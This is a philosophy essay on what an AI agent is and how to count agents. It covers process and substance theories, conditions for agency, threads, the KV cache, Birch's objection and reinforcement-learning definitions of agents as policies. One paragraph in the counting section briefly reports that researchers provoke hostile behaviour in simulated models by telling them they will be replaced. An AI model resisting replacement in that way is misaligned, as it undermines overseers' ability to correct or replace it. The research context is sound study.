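Some processes have no clear boundary. Nobody can say exactly when a hurricane began or which air molecules at its edge belong to it. Organisms can be nearly as hard to delimit. Aphids depend on bacteria that live inside their cells and make nutrients for them, and the bacteria cannot survive elsewhere. Dupré and Nicholson think this favours their view, since we expect processes to have vague edges. But as Morgan replies, expecting vagueness doesn't explain what it consists in, and cars and mountains have vague edges too.

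Vagueness matters more for agents than for hurricanes, because we usually want to know whose action something was. If a model calls a search engine and then emails a customer, it may be unclear whether the search engine is part of the agent that sent the email. Pemberton, in *Individuating processes*, suggests that we could recognise both a process and some of its parts as genuine units, as we do with an organism and its cells. The question of which agent acted may then have several correct answers. Morgan describes a more radical view, in which process is a kind of stuff, like water. We could then ask how much agency was going on in a data centre, but not how many agents were there. He notes that process philosophers of biology don't currently hold this view.

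### Objections from substance theorists

In *Substances, Agents and Processes* (Steward 2020), Helen Steward accepts nearly all the biology. She grants that organisms constantly renew their matter and need to do so, and that unowned processes exist, but she denies that any of this makes organisms processes. Substances in Aristotle's sense were never supposed to be static. His favourite examples were animals, and he distinguished form from matter partly to explain how an animal could change its matter and remain the same animal.

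A process theorist can reply that this makes substances look very much like processes. Morgan quotes a reading of Aristotle on which a living substance is "a semi-permanent warp or bend" in the matter that flows through it, a description that would also fit a whirlpool. But if the two sides describe an animal in almost the same way, we cannot use metabolism to decide between them.

Dupré and Nicholson argue that an egg, a tadpole and an adult frog may share no interesting property except that they are stages of one process. Steward replies that a lasting thing must change continuously and in a way typical of its kind, but needs no unchanging property. She imagines two conjoined tadpoles, one of which turns into a frog while the other remains attached to it as a useless lump. Both are physically continuous with the frog, but only one of them became the frog, and we know which because we know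 how frogs normally develop. A process theorist also needs some such principle to say which stages belong to one process.

Another objection is that if agents are processes, it can seem that no single agent both decides and acts. Most philosophers think that a process has temporal parts, as a football match has two halves, and is never all there at once. If Ann is a process, one part of her decides on Monday to write a letter and another part writes it on Tuesday. The usual reply is that wholes often have properties through their parts. Morgan, who himself defends the view that agents are substances, mentions that we call a person sunburnt when only the ears are burnt. In the same way, Ann both decides and writes, through different parts of her life.

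Steward's deepest worry is that a world of processes could contain no agents, which in her view must be whole animals that move their own parts at their own discretion. But process theorists don't deny that there are wholes. Dupré and Nicholson point out that a liver keeps its cells alive while the cells maintain the liver, and they hold that processes have causal powers, which depend on how they are organised. Steward's argument therefore also needs the premise that a process cannot have the power to act. A wave can knock over a swimmer, which makes it doubtful that only substances have powers. Her objections don't refute the strong claim that an agent is a process, though the biology doesn't establish it.

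### Three conditions for agency

Rain and whirlpools are not agents, so a process theorist still has to say which processes are. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde drew their modest notion of an agent from a comparison of definitions in several fields, and spelled it out as three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
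- Normativity: what the system needs in order to go on existing determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with the environment, and so is the source of what it does.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism is a network of reactions that builds itself and the membrane separating the bacterium from the water. The bacterium depends on this network and membrane, so sugar is good for it and a poison that damages the membrane is bad for it, although nobody decided this. It also changes what it encounters by swimming up the sugar gradient. The last condition excludes cases like that of a hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed, where the movement is good for the patient but the nurse performs the action.

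*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) interprets these conditions more broadly than the common reading, which requires metabolism. It allows that a network of habits can also sustain itself, because using a habit strengthens it. For example, a philosopher writes partly because she thinks of herself as a philosopher, and by writing she continues to be one.

### Why they call a language model a library

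Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the interactional asymmetry condition. They argue that a model fails the individuality condition because people and their tools build and maintain it, rather than its own activity. They add that it is hard even to identify the system, which could be the text that passes through the network, the network's operations, or the hardware, for which it makes no difference what it computes.

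On normativity, they argue that nothing is at stake for the model. Its developers chose the error measure that training reduced, and a bad answer doesn't endanger the computation that produced it. They also cite models' tendency not to notice their own mistakes until somebody asks. That evidence is weaker now, since models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves without a prompt. But the main argument doesn't depend on it, because training could produce self-correction in a system even if nothing is at stake for that system.

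Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous about interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, and they describe its operation as basically reactive. But each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes the path it follows. Memory, planning and tools strengthen this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes.

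They don't think language models are therefore trivial or mere parrots. They distinguish an action, which has a purpose for the one who performs it, from an operation, which an observer can describe as serving some end. A language model's operations are special because its training text is full of people pursuing purposes. Its output therefore has the structure of purposeful speech, and further training keeps that output within limits that people find sensible. By their estimate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from the equivalent of about two million books. They call such a system a "library-that-talks" because it lets people converse with this body of writing, although no author or librarian is there to answer. The user experiences a real conversation and helps to make it one.

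Under the individuality condition, running the file is not enough to make an agent, because an ordinary run neither produces nor sustains the system that runs. The forward passes leave the weights unchanged, and they do not supply the electricity or replace a broken chip. Even the charges that hold the weights in a server's working memory leak away within a fraction of a second, and a separate circuit has to keep restoring them, whether or not the model is answering anyone. A candle flame comes closer to meeting the condition, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it still isn't an agent, since it does nothing to find more wax. Process theorists who take metabolism as their model therefore reject both the file and the running computation as agents.

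They disagree about whether a machine could ever qualify. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares living systems with algorithms and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. Soto, in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, thinks it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and attributes any appearance of it to the agency of their makers. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within objectives that people set, but they don't rule it out for future systems. Meincke's objection applies to any argument that rests only on the fact that all known agents are alive. The individuality condition, as Barandiaran and Almendros state it, requires only that a system sustain itself. A program that earned money, rented its own servers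 and moved its weights whenever a machine failed would partly meet that condition, though whether it counted as a single system might depend on where we drew its boundary.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists reject the demand for self-maintenance. They define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what other states it leads to and what behaviour results, so neither what a system is made of nor what keeps it in existence matters in itself. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a functionalist can comfortably call language models agents. Someone who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella has drawn a conclusion from information about the world. A model that has never felt rain can draw the same conclusion from the same forecast, since the person also drew it without feeling that day's rain.

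Barandiaran and Almendros object that such views make it too easy to count as an agent, because not every output of a system is an action. A man acts when he reaches for his bicycle, but not when the wind blows him against it. A functionalist can agree and, like the standard theory of action, explain the difference by what the man wanted and believed when he reached, without referring to whether he maintains himself.

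It is also hard to show that an agent's goals must come from itself. Evolution gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, and parents give a child many of its aims. A defender of the three conditions can answer that the bacterium will die if it fails, so the norm applies to it regardless of the norm's origin. But hunger strikers act on goals that threaten their survival. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that a hunger striker is preserving an identity made up of habits and commitments. Self-maintenance would then no longer mean staying alive, and a functionalist could ask whether a language model that keeps returning to one stable character is doing something similar.

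If functionalism is right, running a file could be enough for agency, provided the run includes states with the right causes and effects. A file on a disk would still not be acting, because nothing in it changes from one state to another.

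## Which running computation would be the agent

An assistant that negotiates the price of a used car may need a few thousand forward passes, spread over several machines and an afternoon. Anyone who thinks the agent is the running computation has to say how much of this activity makes up one agent. The agent could be a single forward pass, a machine that runs the model, a virtual instance (the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing), or a thread, which is a chain of instances and the option Chalmers favours.

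Chalmers judges such candidates by five requirements, which Beckmann and Butlin list. Whatever we talk to when we talk to a language model should really process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and should match the ones a theorist attributes to it. Chalmers wrote these requirements for conversation partners, but most of them also suit agents. For example, an agent that sends an email presumably has to exist from the first word of the email to the last.

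### A single forward pass

A forward pass has a clear beginning and end. Congdon thinks threads, if they exist at all, are about the size of one forward pass, because each token results from the context so far and the weights that process it. In Congdon's thought experiment, two models from rival companies take turns producing the tokens of a single reply. Congdon hasn't tried this but expects the reply to make sense. If so, coherent text doesn't prove that a single lasting thing wrote it.

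But a pass is too short for most of what we call acting. Suppose the buyer's assistant writes "I can offer £4,000, because the tyres need replacing." Writing this sentence takes around fifteen passes. No single pass makes the offer, so if each pass is an agent, no agent made it. Similarly, one run of the heater controller can switch the heater on, but keeping the room near 20 degrees takes a series of runs.

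Occasionally one pass is enough for a whole action. If a bank's software uses a model to decide whether to approve a payment and accepts a single token, "yes" or "no", then one pass and one random draw determine whether the payment goes through. Someone could call that pass an agent, but it would end before its action had any effect.

### A machine that runs the model

A computer in a data centre lasts longer, and people already say that machines do things. But machines and conversations don't correspond one to one.

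Several machines usually work on one conversation, which engineers call distributed processing. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes. That is far more than one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large models) can hold, so many GPUs each do part of every forward pass. Conversations also move between sites. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from Chalmers in which servers in New York, Texas and California each process one of three successive messages, so no single machine is involved in the whole conversation.

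One machine also works on several conversations at once, which engineers call multi-tenancy. Fetching weights from memory is slow, so a chip typically fetches a block of them once and multiplies it by numbers from many conversations. The same chip could be computing the buyer's offer and the seller's refusal in the same thousandth of a second. If the chip were the agent, it would be trying both to lower the price and to raise it.

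In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) asks what this interweaving would mean for consciousness. Suppose the computations behind one chat reply would produce a conscious mind if a machine ran them alone. When a cluster of GPUs mixes them with the computations behind other replies, we could say the cluster contains many minds, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

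The choice seems easier for agency, because we need the buyer's and seller's separate goals to explain the haggling. This need favours counting more than one agent.

A law firm can be one agent although its lawyers work on many cases, so someone could argue that the agent here is also something larger, such as all the company's servers together. But lawyers in a firm share information and turn away clients whose interests conflict, while the software that assigns conversations to chips is designed to keep the chips busy, regardless of what the conversations are about.

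Beckmann and Butlin use Shiller's distinction between two ways of looking for a mind. A "systems-first" approach picks out a physical system, then asks whether it has the right functional organisation. A "patterns-first" approach looks for the organisation and accepts whatever hardware supports it, even if that hardware is spread across a continent. They think the patterns-first approach is more promising for language models, because no piece of hardware corresponds neatly to one conversation.

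### Following the conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the things we talk to as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay, retells his comparison of these entities to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines in many places keep the cart's contents up to date, but the cart is still real, and a customer can put a book in it today and buy the book tomorrow.

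A virtual instance lasts as long as one model keeps running on one conversation. However, many services switch models during a conversation, for example to send a hard question to a slower model that reasons for longer. Chalmers thinks that the user may still be talking to the same thing afterwards. He therefore prefers threads, which he defines by a successor relation between instances, where an instance is a piece of hardware running a model. In the definition that Congdon quotes, the conversational history of an instance is its context plus the latest input and output. The relation is then:

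I′ is the successor of I if the system routes the conversational history of I to I′, to serve as the context of I′.

An instance that receives the same conversation twice in a row is its own successor. Since one machine works on many conversations, Chalmers builds threads from "instance-slices". A slice is an instance paired with the period in which it processes one step of one conversation. A thread is a series of slices, each the successor of the one before. If a conversation goes from New York to Texas and back, its thread is:

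(New York, step 1) → (Texas, step 2) → (New York, step 3)

The New York machine can belong to many other threads in the meantime.

Chalmers's definition of a thread doesn't require the model to stay the same. If GPT-5's quick version answers one message and its reasoning version answers the next, the conversation is still one thread by this definition, because the reasoning version receives the whole history. Congdon suggests that such a conversation contains two threads.

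The definition also allows threads to fork. When a user asks for a second version of a reply, the service sends the same history to an instance again, and both versions continue from the same point. We could call this one thread with two branches or two threads with a shared beginning. The choice matters little until the branches act differently, for example if one accepts the seller's price and the other ends the negotiation.

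The shopping cart raises a doubt about whether a thread is a running computation. The cart exists overnight, when nobody is changing it, because the shop keeps a record. Similarly, if a user stops on Monday and returns on Tuesday, a saved transcript may be all that connects the two halves of the thread. The thread is then either a process with long gaps or a lasting thing that consists largely of stored text. Someone who identifies the agent with a thread because a stored parameter file does nothing has to explain why the agent's survival depends on a stored transcript.

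### Birch's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing we could be talking to lasts through a conversation. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) quote his 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness, where he writes that every step of a conversation is a separate processing event. Ten replies might come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres, he writes, connected only by the written record. He calls the feeling that someone is there throughout the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

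Birch compares this with a change in British medicine. Patients used to see the same doctor each time, and now they often see a different one, who reads their notes. If doctors passed on full transcripts of every appointment, patients would still be seeing different doctors.

Keeling and Street reply that two human doctors differ in ways that two running copies of a model don't. If the second doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous. Keeling and Street admit that this reply doesn't help when a service sends some messages to a smaller model. The reply also may not show that there is only one doctor. Two exact duplicates could work in the same building on the same morning, and most people would count them as two doctors.

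Birch also argues that the internal states at one step leave much about the next step's states undetermined, partly because the software draws tokens at random. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with the example of a person who lists possible activities, gives each a probability and lets a random draw decide. If the draw selects a walk, the person who goes for the walk is still the person who wrote the list. According to the essay, Birch has since added a footnote about the case of zero temperature, where the software always takes the most likely token.

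This seems right about chance, since it would be strange if an interlocutor existed at a temperature of 0 but not at 0.5. But the person who wrote the list has a body and a memory that last through the draw, and Birch asks whether anything comparable lasts from one step of a conversation to the next.

### What the KV cache carries

Beckmann and Butlin think the KV cache provides the missing connection between passes, because each pass uses the keys and values saved from earlier passes as well as the words they produced.

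Beckmann and Butlin count these links in Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. It has 80 layers, each with 8 heads that save keys and values. When the model processes token 101, there are 100 earlier positions:

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions = 64,000 links

Each link carries 128 numbers, which makes about 8.2 million in all. The transcript of the same stretch is only 100 tokens long.

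The size of this figure doesn't establish that anything psychological connects the passes. Video software also computes each frame from many saved numbers about earlier frames, and nobody thinks a film has a mind. What the links carry matters more. Beckmann and Butlin's best example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" was present at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line.

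Later passes draw on this pattern through the saved keys and values, and it steers their choice of words towards the rhyme. The pattern forms before the action, guides it and causes the result it represents, much as an intention does. This is also a good reason not to identify the agent with a single pass. The plan arises in one pass and the line takes several more to write, so only something that spans all of them both plans and writes the line.

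Birch's argument also mentions that many large models, such as Kimi K3, are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Birch describes such a model as directing a query to one of many separate sub-networks, or experts. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the model selects experts for each token in each layer, and the selection affects only the step that processes that token by itself. All tokens go through the same attention layers, so changing experts doesn't break the links between passes.

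Birch could respond that the cache adds no information to the transcript and the weights, because a program can delete the whole cache and recompute it from them. This is true, but the transcript alone does not contain the plan to end on "rabbit", and a different model could read the same text and plan a different ending. While the cache stays in memory, the earlier computation also causes the later one directly, without going through the text. Beckmann and Butlin's reply is therefore strongest for a conversation that stays on one server, while Birch's main example is a conversation that keeps moving between servers.

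### Changing the server or the model

When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the company could copy the KV cache across, but Beckmann and Butlin say that companies usually rebuild it because storing and sending caches is expensive. The new server runs the transcript through the network again, a step called pre-filling, and can process all the tokens in parallel because it already has them. The weights are the same, so the new keys and values match the old ones apart from tiny rounding differences. If the move happens halfway through the rhyme, pre-filling also rebuilds the plan for "rabbit".

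We could say that each server has its own virtual instance, which begins by reconstructing what happened on the previous server, or that a single virtual instance continues after an interruption. Beckmann and Butlin find the second description plausible because the internal states are nearly the same. If the company copied the cache itself, the internal states would continue without reconstruction.

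More is lost when the model changes. The new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it has to process the transcript with its own weights and build its own cache. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch just after the words "His hunger". The new model receives those two words but not the old model's plan for what comes next, and might continue "grew into a lifelong habit". It will probably represent the topic of the conversation much as the old model did, but many other representations will differ. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models most likely contains two minds in succession. They accept that this is arguable, since brain surgery might conceivably do something similar to a person.

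How much a change of model disrupts an agent depends on how much of what the agent is trying to do is in the text. Suppose a user's first message tells the assistant to pay no more than £4,000 for the car. The second model can read this and keep negotiating towards the same goal. But if the first model was about to bring up the worn tyres and hadn't written anything about them, that plan may be lost. Many agents list their steps before starting a long task, and a new model can continue from that list. The less a change of model interrupts an agent, the more reasonable it is to identify the agent with the thread.

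Keeling and Street give a different reason to think that something survives a change of model. They argue that the character a user talks to emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, and was never inside a model. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that mental states are real if attributing them lets us predict behaviour more efficiently than a physical description would. By this test, a character can have lasting beliefs and desires even if several models take turns to produce its words.

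Keeling and Street recognize that the test could count too many things as minds. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons, we can predict the game quite well from what the two characters want. But the players are the only minds involved, because their own psychology explains the game more simply. Keeling and Street deny that a conversation with a language model has a similarly simple explanation. Even if they are right, their account fits companion chatbots better than agents that do work. An agent repairing software overnight may have no user to help sustain its character, but it still acts towards a goal.

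A user can gradually push a helpful assistant into a persona with quite different values while the model and server stay the same. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an "instance-persona" view, on which a new mind begins when the persona changes. They compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his skull. We normally say that Gage survived as a changed man. The new persona likewise has access to everything in the KV cache, so on this view it would begin with another mind's memories. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as a real drawback, but they do not reject the view, because a persona has more consistent values than a whole conversation that changes character halfway through.

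### One day's work, counted

Suppose a company copies one parameter file to three servers, which together handle 1,000 conversations in a day. The software generates 500 tokens in each conversation. In 100 of the conversations it switches once, for good, to a second model on a fourth server. Leaving aside the processing of prompts and transcripts, the candidates give these totals:

| Candidate | Calculation | Total |
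|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1,000 × 500 | 500,000 |
| Server running a model | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| Virtual instance | (900 × 1) + (100 × 2) | 1,100 |
| Thread | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |

There are 100 more virtual instances than threads because 100 conversations changed models. People can agree about what the chips did and still disagree about these 100 cases.

The total for virtual instances also depends on whether an instance survives a change of server. Suppose that 200 of the other 900 conversations each move once between the three original servers, and the receiving server rebuilds the cache each time. The total rises to 1,300 if each server has its own virtual instance, but stays at 1,100 if an instance survives the rebuilding. The number of threads is 1,000 either way. On the model-persona view, which treats a persona as one mind wherever the model takes it on, there might be only two minds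 all day, one helpful assistant for each model.

### Counting for a purpose

Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much writing on language models takes their identity for granted without a framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, based partly on an analogy with software and partly on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise the idea, different contexts call for counting at different levels. For example, a library with six copies of a novel has one book or six, depending on why someone is asking.

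The company in the example could use every row of the table. Its engineers need the number of forward passes to estimate electricity use, and the number of servers to plan repairs. If a flaw in the second model makes it give bad advice, they need to find the 100 virtual instances that ran it. A customer who complains about a conversation will usually care about the whole thread.

But a unit can be useful to count without being an agent. Counting forward passes helps us estimate electricity use, even if no pass does anything we would call an action. Jones and colleagues' approach therefore removes the need for a single correct count of language models, but we still need another reason to call the things we count agents.

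How we count agents can also change our answer about who did what. Suppose the first model promises a customer a refund, the service switches models, and the second model refuses to give it. If the agent is the thread, one agent broke its promise, but if the agent is the virtual instance, one agent made the promise and another refused to keep it. The customer can reasonably insist on the first description, since the company presented the conversation as one exchange. The second description is more useful to an engineer looking for the cause of the refusal.

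What a model treats as itself may also affect its behaviour. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on AI identity, reports experiments in which telling an AI to identify with a different unit could change how it acted as much as giving it different goals. Researchers sometimes provoke hostile behaviour in simulations by telling a model that a newer one will soon replace its weights, as though this were death. A model that identifies with a persona or a whole family of models could see the replacement as more like growing older.

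## The view that the agent is a policy interacting with an environment

In the company's day of 1,000 conversations, two models produced every reply. Someone could say that only two agents were at work, however many servers and threads there were, if they cared only about how each reply depends on what came before it. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error to obtain rewards, has a precise version of this idea. Its standard diagram has boxes for the agent and the environment, with an arrow for actions from the agent to the environment and an arrow for observations back.

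### The agent as a function

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, start from a finite set A of actions and a finite set O of observations. A history is a sequence that alternates between the two, such as "heater on, 19 degrees, heater on, 20 degrees". They define an agent as a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each action:

λ : H → Δ(A)

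Here H is the set of all histories, and Δ(A) is the set of all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. The environment is a similar function, which takes a history and the latest action and returns a probability for each observation:

e : H × A → Δ(O)

The heater controller has two actions, on and off. Suppose its thermometer reports only "cold" (below 20 degrees) or "warm" (20 or above). Each step consists of an action followed by an observation, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible steps and 4³ = 64 possible histories of three steps. But the controller always switches the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". If it starts with the heater off, only the three readings can vary, so at most 2³ = 8 of the 64 histories can occur. A run follows one of them, such as off, cold, on, cold, on, warm.

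The function covers all 64 histories, including the 56 that this controller never produces. Because it contains far more than any run, a policy theorist doesn't identify the agent with a run.

### A language model in this form

No computer can store a history of unlimited length. Abel and colleagues therefore define a *bounded agent* as one that we can describe with four things:

- a finite set S of states
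- a starting state s₀
- a policy π, which gives a probability for each action in each state
- an update rule u, which computes the next state from the current state, the last action and the new observation.

At every step, the agent's behaviour depends on the history only through its state:

λ(· | hₜ) = π(· | sₜ), where sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The simplified controller needs only two states, "the last reading was cold" and "the last reading was warm". It starts in the "warm" state, and each new reading replaces the old one.

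For a language model, the state can be the pair (θ, c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the context. Let an action a be a whole message from the model, and an observation o whatever comes back from the user or a tool. Then:

s₀ = (θ, c₀)

π(a | θ, c) = the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a

u((θ, c), a, o) = (θ, c + a + o)

The starting context c₀ contains the developer's instructions, and the plus signs mean joining texts end to end. If successive forward passes give a message's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the policy gives the whole message a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The set of states is finite because a computer stores each weight with limited precision and the context has a maximum length. Once the context is full, the update rule has to drop some text.

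The state excludes the KV cache because a program can recompute it from the weights θ and the context. The update rule extends the context but leaves θ unchanged, so the policy is frozen. During training, the update rule would also change θ.

### What the file, the machine and the run contribute

The parameter file supplies θ, but the function also depends on what runs the file, as with the number of attention heads in microgpt. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, express this dependence in their notation. A program l running on a machine M implements the function

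f = Agent(l, M)

The function a program implements depends on the machine it runs on, even when it runs without errors, because doing nothing counts as an output. Russell and Subramanian describe an automated mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. The same program could sort every letter correctly on a fast computer and jam the sorter on a slow one, so it would implement a different function on each. Similarly, a language model that bids in online auctions might implement one function on a fast server and another on a server so slow that its bids arrive too late.

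The file, the software and the machine together determine the function, and each run produces one of the many histories the function covers.

### Which agents are the same

By this definition, two networks that compute the same function are one agent. The two versions of microgpt that differ only by a swapped pair of units are therefore one agent, and the heater controller that stores −1 and 20 is the same agent as the one that stores −2 and 40. A vast printed table that listed the right probabilities for every history would also be the same agent, since Abel and colleagues say that their definition does not depend on the mechanisms that produce behaviour. This is still true under the four-part description of a bounded agent, which requires only that some suitable set of states, policy and update rule exist.

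The two assistants negotiating over the used car could be one agent or two, depending on how we describe their instructions, and both descriptions fit the computation exactly. If we treat the instructions as the first observation, both assistants are the same function with different histories, so there is one agent. If we treat the instructions as part of the starting state, there are two functions, so there are two agents.

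Under this definition, a service that switches models during a conversation can be one agent. Suppose it sends every tenth message to a slower model. The service as a whole still assigns a probability to each possible reply after each history, so it is a single policy. This agrees with the view that one thread continues through the switch, but gives that view little support, because the same reasoning applies to two companies' models taking turns to produce tokens.

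The definition also doesn't require an agent to have goals, so a controller that leaves the heater on forever satisfies it. The designer of the problem chooses the reward function separately, and Abel and colleagues leave open whether it is part of the agent or arrives with the observations. If an agent is something that acts towards goals, being a function from histories to actions isn't enough.

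### Functions don't act

A more basic objection is that a function is abstract, so it can't delete a customer's account or do anything else.

The natural reply is that the definition is a model of agents and is not meant to describe what they are made of. An astronomer may treat a planet as a single point with a mass without believing that planets have no size. Russell and Subramanian take this approach, treating an agent as a physical thing that we wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, and the agent function as an abstract description of it. It is more charitable to read Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) as also choosing a level of description than as making a stronger claim. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, they write that they see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy", but they also contrast their definition with mechanistic accounts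 of agency.

This reply protects the mathematics, but it also means we can't use the mathematics to decide whether the agent is the lasting thing or the process. Someone who thinks the agent is an installed model and someone who thinks it is a running computation could write down the same λ. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related complaint, that the field has standard mathematical models of environments but has paid much less attention to modelling agents.

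A policy theorist can make a more substantial claim, that an agent is a physical system that implements a policy while its actions and observations form a loop. If someone disconnects the heater controller from the heater and feeds it a recording of yesterday's temperatures, the chip runs the same computation as yesterday, but it no longer keeps a room near 20 degrees, and its outputs don't affect what it reads next. If the controller was acting towards a goal yesterday and isn't today, the computation can't account for the difference. The loop also explains how an agent can correct its mistakes, since a failed action leads to a different observation.

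The example is less convincing for more sophisticated systems. Suppose a pilot in a flight simulator doesn't know that the instruments are replaying a recording. The pilot's movements don't affect the instruments, but the pilot is still trying to land the plane. Without the loop, the pilot can't succeed but is still an agent. Whether a language model with faked tool results is more like the pilot or the heater controller depends on whether anything inside it amounts to trying. A policy theorist who accepts such internal states needs more than the loop to explain agency.

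### The policy or the learner

Researchers in reinforcement learning don't all use "agent" to mean a policy. Adib Yaghmaie and Ljung (2021) say in *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* that people commonly use the two words interchangeably, but that this is conceptually incorrect. They treat the policy as one possible component of an agent, alongside an estimate of future rewards and a model of the environment. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, use "agent" for the entity that learns, which they specify by a policy and an algorithm for updating it.

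The difference can affect how well a system performs. In a paper on continual learning, Abel and colleagues tested two learners in an environment with ten hidden versions of a maze-like grid. At each step, the version had a 0.001 probability of changing, which moved the walls and rewards. One learner kept adjusting its behaviour at a constant rate, while the other gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. The learner that kept adjusting earned more reward on average, because a policy that suits one version can fail in the next.

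If the agent is the learner, a released parameter file is a record of the policy it had learned by the time training stopped. The system a user talks to would then lack part of the original agent, because it has the policy but not the algorithm that changed the weights.

However, a frozen language model can also learn in some sense. Abel and colleagues proved that any agent can be described as switching among other "base agents" as its history grows, and that there are infinitely many ways to choose the base agents. They say that an agent has stopped learning, relative to a choice of base agents, if it eventually behaves like one of them forever. If each base agent is a language model with different weights, a frozen model never switches and so has stopped learning. But if each base agent responds only to the latest message, the same model can keep switching, and so keep learning. For example,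 it may answer "And in French?" differently depending on whether the user has just asked for a translation or the name of a cheese.

### Where the agent stops

To write down an agent's function, we first have to decide what counts as its actions and observations. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) showed that this decision can change important properties of an agent even though the software stays the same. For example, programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink each screen image before a neural network processes it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent observes small images, or as part of the agent, so that it observes full-size ones.

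Suppose two situations are equally common and look identical after shrinking. One gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the network predicts 0.5 for both. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the agent observes only one situation, and 0.5 is the correct expected reward. If it belongs to the agent, there are two situations, and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each.

Jiang lists other things that depend on the boundary, including which policy is best. An agent that observes full images could in principle use details that the small images lack. But the average reward of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, doesn't change. In the example it is 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary.

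Whether an agent chooses at random also depends on where the boundary between agent and environment lies. A language model agent chooses its tokens at random if its random-number generator is part of the agent, but if the generator is part of the environment, the agent observes the generator's numbers, which determine its choice together with its other observations.

For language models, the practical question is whether the surrounding software belongs to the agent. Engineers call this software a harness. It carries out the model's requests to use tools, returns the results and manages its memory. Recent works draw the boundary in different places:

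- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the harness as what turns a stateless text generator into a goal-directed agent, so the agent includes both.
- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, give the agent an explicit memory with its own states and update rule, and equip it with external tools.
- *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) counts dialogue histories among the possible states of the environment, along with the responses of external tools.

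If the dialogue history is outside the agent, a frozen language model has no changing state of its own and observes the whole context afresh each time.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) presents a system for which the choice matters more. Its language model is frozen, but the system writes notes and small programs called skills, stores them in files and revises them when a task goes wrong. For each new task, a router picks a skill and gives it to the model. In the paper's notation, the resulting policy is

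π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here M is the library of skills, μ is the probability that the router picks skill c, p is the language model's probability of taking action a after reading that skill, and the sum is over all the skills. Suppose a shop's system has one skill for refunds and one for repairs, and for a certain complaint the router picks the refund skill with probability 0.8 and the repair skill with probability 0.2. The model offers a refund with probability 0.9 after reading the refund skill and 0.1 after reading the repair skill. The probability of a refund is then (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. If the router's probabilities later change to 0.2 for the refund skill and 0.8 for the repair skill, the probability of a refund falls to 0.26, although no weight in the language model has changed.

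The effects are large in practice too. Compared with a static baseline, the evolving library improved accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on a set of tasks for general AI assistants and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields. Whether this means that the agent learned depends on the boundary:

| Inside the agent | What the agent observes | What changes when the library grows |
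|---|---|---|
| Weights and network code | The whole context | The environment |
| These and the context | Messages, tool results and skills from the library | The environment |
| These, the skill library and its router | Messages and tool results | The agent |
| These and the tools | Messages and whatever reaches the tools from outside | The agent |

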